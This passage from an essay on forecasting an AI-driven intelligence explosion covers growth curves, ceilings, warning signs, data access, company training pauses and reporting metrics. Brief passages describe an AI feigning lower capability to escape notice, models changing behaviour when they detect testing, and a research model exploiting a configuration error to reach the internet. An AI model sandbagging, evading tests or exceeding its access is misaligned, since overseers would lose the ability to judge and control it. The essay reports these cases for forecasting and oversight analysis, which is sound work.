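However, forecasters also have to extrapolate from measures of the loop. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in late 2027. If it follows a standard S-shaped curve, it will pass 90% in January 2027. It might also stall at 40% because the remaining tasks are the hardest. All three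 paths fit the two data points, so the dragon-king forecaster has a better measure to watch but still has to assume the shape of the curve.

### How far it goes

The curve contains almost no information about where growth stops. On a hyperbola with r = 1.5 and ten years left before the blow-up, capability has risen a hundredfold after 9 years, ten-thousandfold after 9.9 years and a millionfold after 9.99 years. Someone who knew that time to the day still wouldn't know which of those levels capability would reach.

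A ceiling also leaves little trace beforehand. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models one by subtracting a term that starts small:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

f(A) is the speed at which capability A would improve without a ceiling, and capability levels off where f(A) equals K. If f(A) is kA^r with r = 1.5, capability at a tenth of its final level is still improving at 97% of the speed it would have without the ceiling, and a 3% slowdown is easy to miss in noisy data.

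Estimates of the ceiling have to come from the things that growth uses up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the computing power in the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before it hit limits such as the supply of electricity. If algorithms kept improving in the same proportion to computing power as before, they would become another 1,000 times as efficient. Together, these gains would amount to a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold a year up to March 2025.

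This kind of estimate is equally useful whether or not the takeoff would be a dragon king. Its weak part is the factor of 1,000 for algorithms. Engineers can count power stations, but this factor is another extrapolation, and AI researchers might beat it easily or run out of ideas long before reaching it.

The paper by Hinton and his colleagues avoids the problem by forecasting a speed-up instead of a final level. As 董 reports it, full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns to research hold up. If progress followed a pure hyperbola, its growth rate would rise tenfold in the first nine-tenths of the time left before it became infinite. Infinity would then come only about two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the forecast stops just before the stretch in which the simple model is least believable.

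### The limits of measuring returns

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that no amount of careful measurement would tell us whether a singularity was coming. The time left before a blow-up is the sum of the times taken to pass through every level of capability from the present one upwards. As long as capability keeps growing, any finite range of levels takes a finite time, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on levels that nobody has reached.

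For example, r could be 1.5 until capability reached a thousand times its present level and then fall to 1. Growth would look explosive at first, but no singularity would follow. Or r could be 0.5 over the same range and 1.5 above it, in which case growth would not look explosive at first, but a singularity would follow. Returns measured over a finite range therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity. Ord still treats an exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it.

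Monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30%, as in his example, is super-exponential but not hyperbolic. A forecaster who assumed it was hyperbolic would have to keep postponing the predicted blow-up. On a hyperbola, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up. Here the inverses are 10, 5 and 3.3 months. A line through the first two reaches zero in month three, when growth is actually 30%. A line through the second and third reaches zero in month five, when growth will be 50%. By month twelve, capability has grown about 310-fold, but the predicted blow-up is still eleven months away.

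One reply is that a well-supported formula would make prediction possible again. Ord concedes this, saying his conclusion holds only "without strong assumptions about the functional form". Economists could test Jones's equation on many technologies, as engineers learn from earlier landslides, and then apply it to AI with more confidence.

How much this would help depends on how far ahead one wants to look. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers the equation dA/dt = kA·log A, which could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. A would then grow super-exponentially but never reach infinity. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers and their number is growing by 20% a year. The exponent measured at that point would be 1.14, and a hyperbola with that exponent would reach infinity in about 35 years. Under the paper's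 equation, there would be about 140 million researchers on that date, growing by 54% a year.

For the first five years, though, the two curves are almost the same, and growth rises to about 23% a year on both. So the reply works for short forecasts, where a formula only has to be roughly right, but not for predicting the blow-up time, which requires the formula to hold at levels far above any that researchers have tested. Ord thinks A·log A would hold only in a narrow range of circumstances, but because the curves start out so similar, present data could do little to rule it out.

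### Warning signs and the time they leave

If the takeoff is a dragon king, it may give some warning. Sornette and Osorio derive one such sign for a system that random disturbances push around while it approaches a threshold:

variance = σ²/(2x)

Here σ² is the strength of the disturbances and x is the distance to the threshold. As the system gets closer to the threshold, it recovers more slowly from each disturbance, so the variance of its fluctuations grows. If x shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, the variance doubles in the first five years and is ten times its starting value after nine.

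Most of the signal arrives late, and detecting it takes many readings. With 20 independent readings, an estimate of variance is typically off by about a third. At one reading per model, a company that released a model every three months would need five years to provide that many. The formula is also at best an analogy for takeoff, because it describes fluctuations around a stable state, whereas AI capability has been climbing all along.

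Generation time is a more direct sign. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring frontier companies to report their current generation times. The most important are those for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Doubling times can't substitute for generation times. If one company quadruples capability every six months and another doubles it every three, both have a doubling time of three months, but the second completes each generation in half the time. If the first company's generations stay at six months while the gain from each one rises from 4-fold to 16-fold to 256-fold, its doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 to 0.75, and will approach zero if the pattern continues. Capability still can't reach infinity at any date, because the company completes only two generations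 a year.

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In an AI takeoff, research would speed up while people and institutions mostly stayed at their old pace. Suppose a clear warning sign appears when AI research is running at twice its normal speed, the speed doubles every six months, and a legislature takes two years to pass a law. By the time the law passes, AI research will have made about as much progress as it would have made in 22 years at the old pace.

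### Who could see it coming

On the trend answer, everyone can make much the same forecast, because the history of population and output is public. On the dragon-king answer, a few companies hold the most useful data. Their staff know what unreleased models can do and how much of the research they do, while the public sees only finished products and whatever figures the companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong benchmark results but warn that weak ones could go unpublished.

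A laboratory could therefore forecast a takeoff that is a black swan to the public, much as the farmer knows the date of Thanksgiving and the turkey doesn't. Publication delays alone could cause this difference. If research is running at ten times its old pace, a figure published six months late is out of date by what used to be five years of progress.

The laboratory might also be surprised, despite having better data than the public, if it relies on tests of how its models behave. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to appear less capable for a year. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them and change their behaviour, so tests could underestimate how often the models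 would misbehave in real work.

### Forecasts and pauses

Companies can also respond to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had been involved in a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI was not yet sure about Astra, so it was acting partly on a forecast.

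The September pause was a response to an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began. Both pauses are evidence that a company can interrupt the loop, but only the August pause is evidence that a prediction can lead it to do so.

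On a hyperbola, a short pause barely changes the date of the blow-up. Stopping all progress for 11 days delays it by 11 days, or by less if rival companies carry on. A lasting slowdown matters more. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If safety measures made all AI research 20% more expensive and slowed it in proportion, the time left would grow by 20%, for example from ten years to twelve.

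Forecasters can allow for such responses by making conditional predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff by 2030 a 60% chance if nobody restricts AI research and a 10% chance if governments do, and thinks there is a 50% chance of restrictions. The overall probability is then 35%. If governments impose restrictions and no takeoff follows, the 60% prediction remains untested, but readers who were given only the 35% figure would not know that.

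### What to measure

The two answers recommend different measurements.

| | If the takeoff is a trend | If it is a dragon king |
|---|---|---|
| **What to track** | population, output and AI capability over long periods | returns to research, the share automated and generation times |
| **Who has the data** | mostly statistical agencies and independent evaluators | mostly AI companies |
| **Main use** | estimating r and projecting a date | noticing that the loop is getting stronger |
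| **Main weakness** | small errors in r move the date by decades | clear signs may come late or stay secret |

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, nearly all of which would suit a takeoff that is a dragon king. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and they name four metrics as promising candidates: how far companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, how companies divide their computing power among research activities, and what share of research spending goes to computing. Outsiders could estimate the division of computing power and the number of researchers from public sources.

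They stress that no metric is reliable alone. Spending on computing might rise because AI is replacing researchers, or only because training runs are getting bigger. If the number of researchers also falls and more of the computing power goes to running AI internally, replacement is the more likely explanation. Generation time isn't among the 14 metrics, so Ord's proposal would fill a gap.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could protect commercial secrets by reporting some figures as industry-wide averages. Averages would be enough for following a broad trend, but they could hide a dragon king. If one company has automated 90% of its research and four others have automated 10%, the average is 26%, and readers couldn't tell from it that one company had nearly closed the loop.

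InfoCom reports that Hinton and his colleagues call for auditors inside the leading companies. They also want companies to be required to report how much research is automated, how fast it is progressing, how research spending is divided and how AI is used in high-stakes research decisions. They propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow.

An enforced limit on capability growth would make the date easier to predict on either answer. If capability could rise by no more than 5% a month, a hundredfold increase would take at least seven years and ten months, whatever the value of r. But regulators would first have to choose a scale for measuring capability, because a limit of 5% a month on A allows A² to grow by just over 10% a month.
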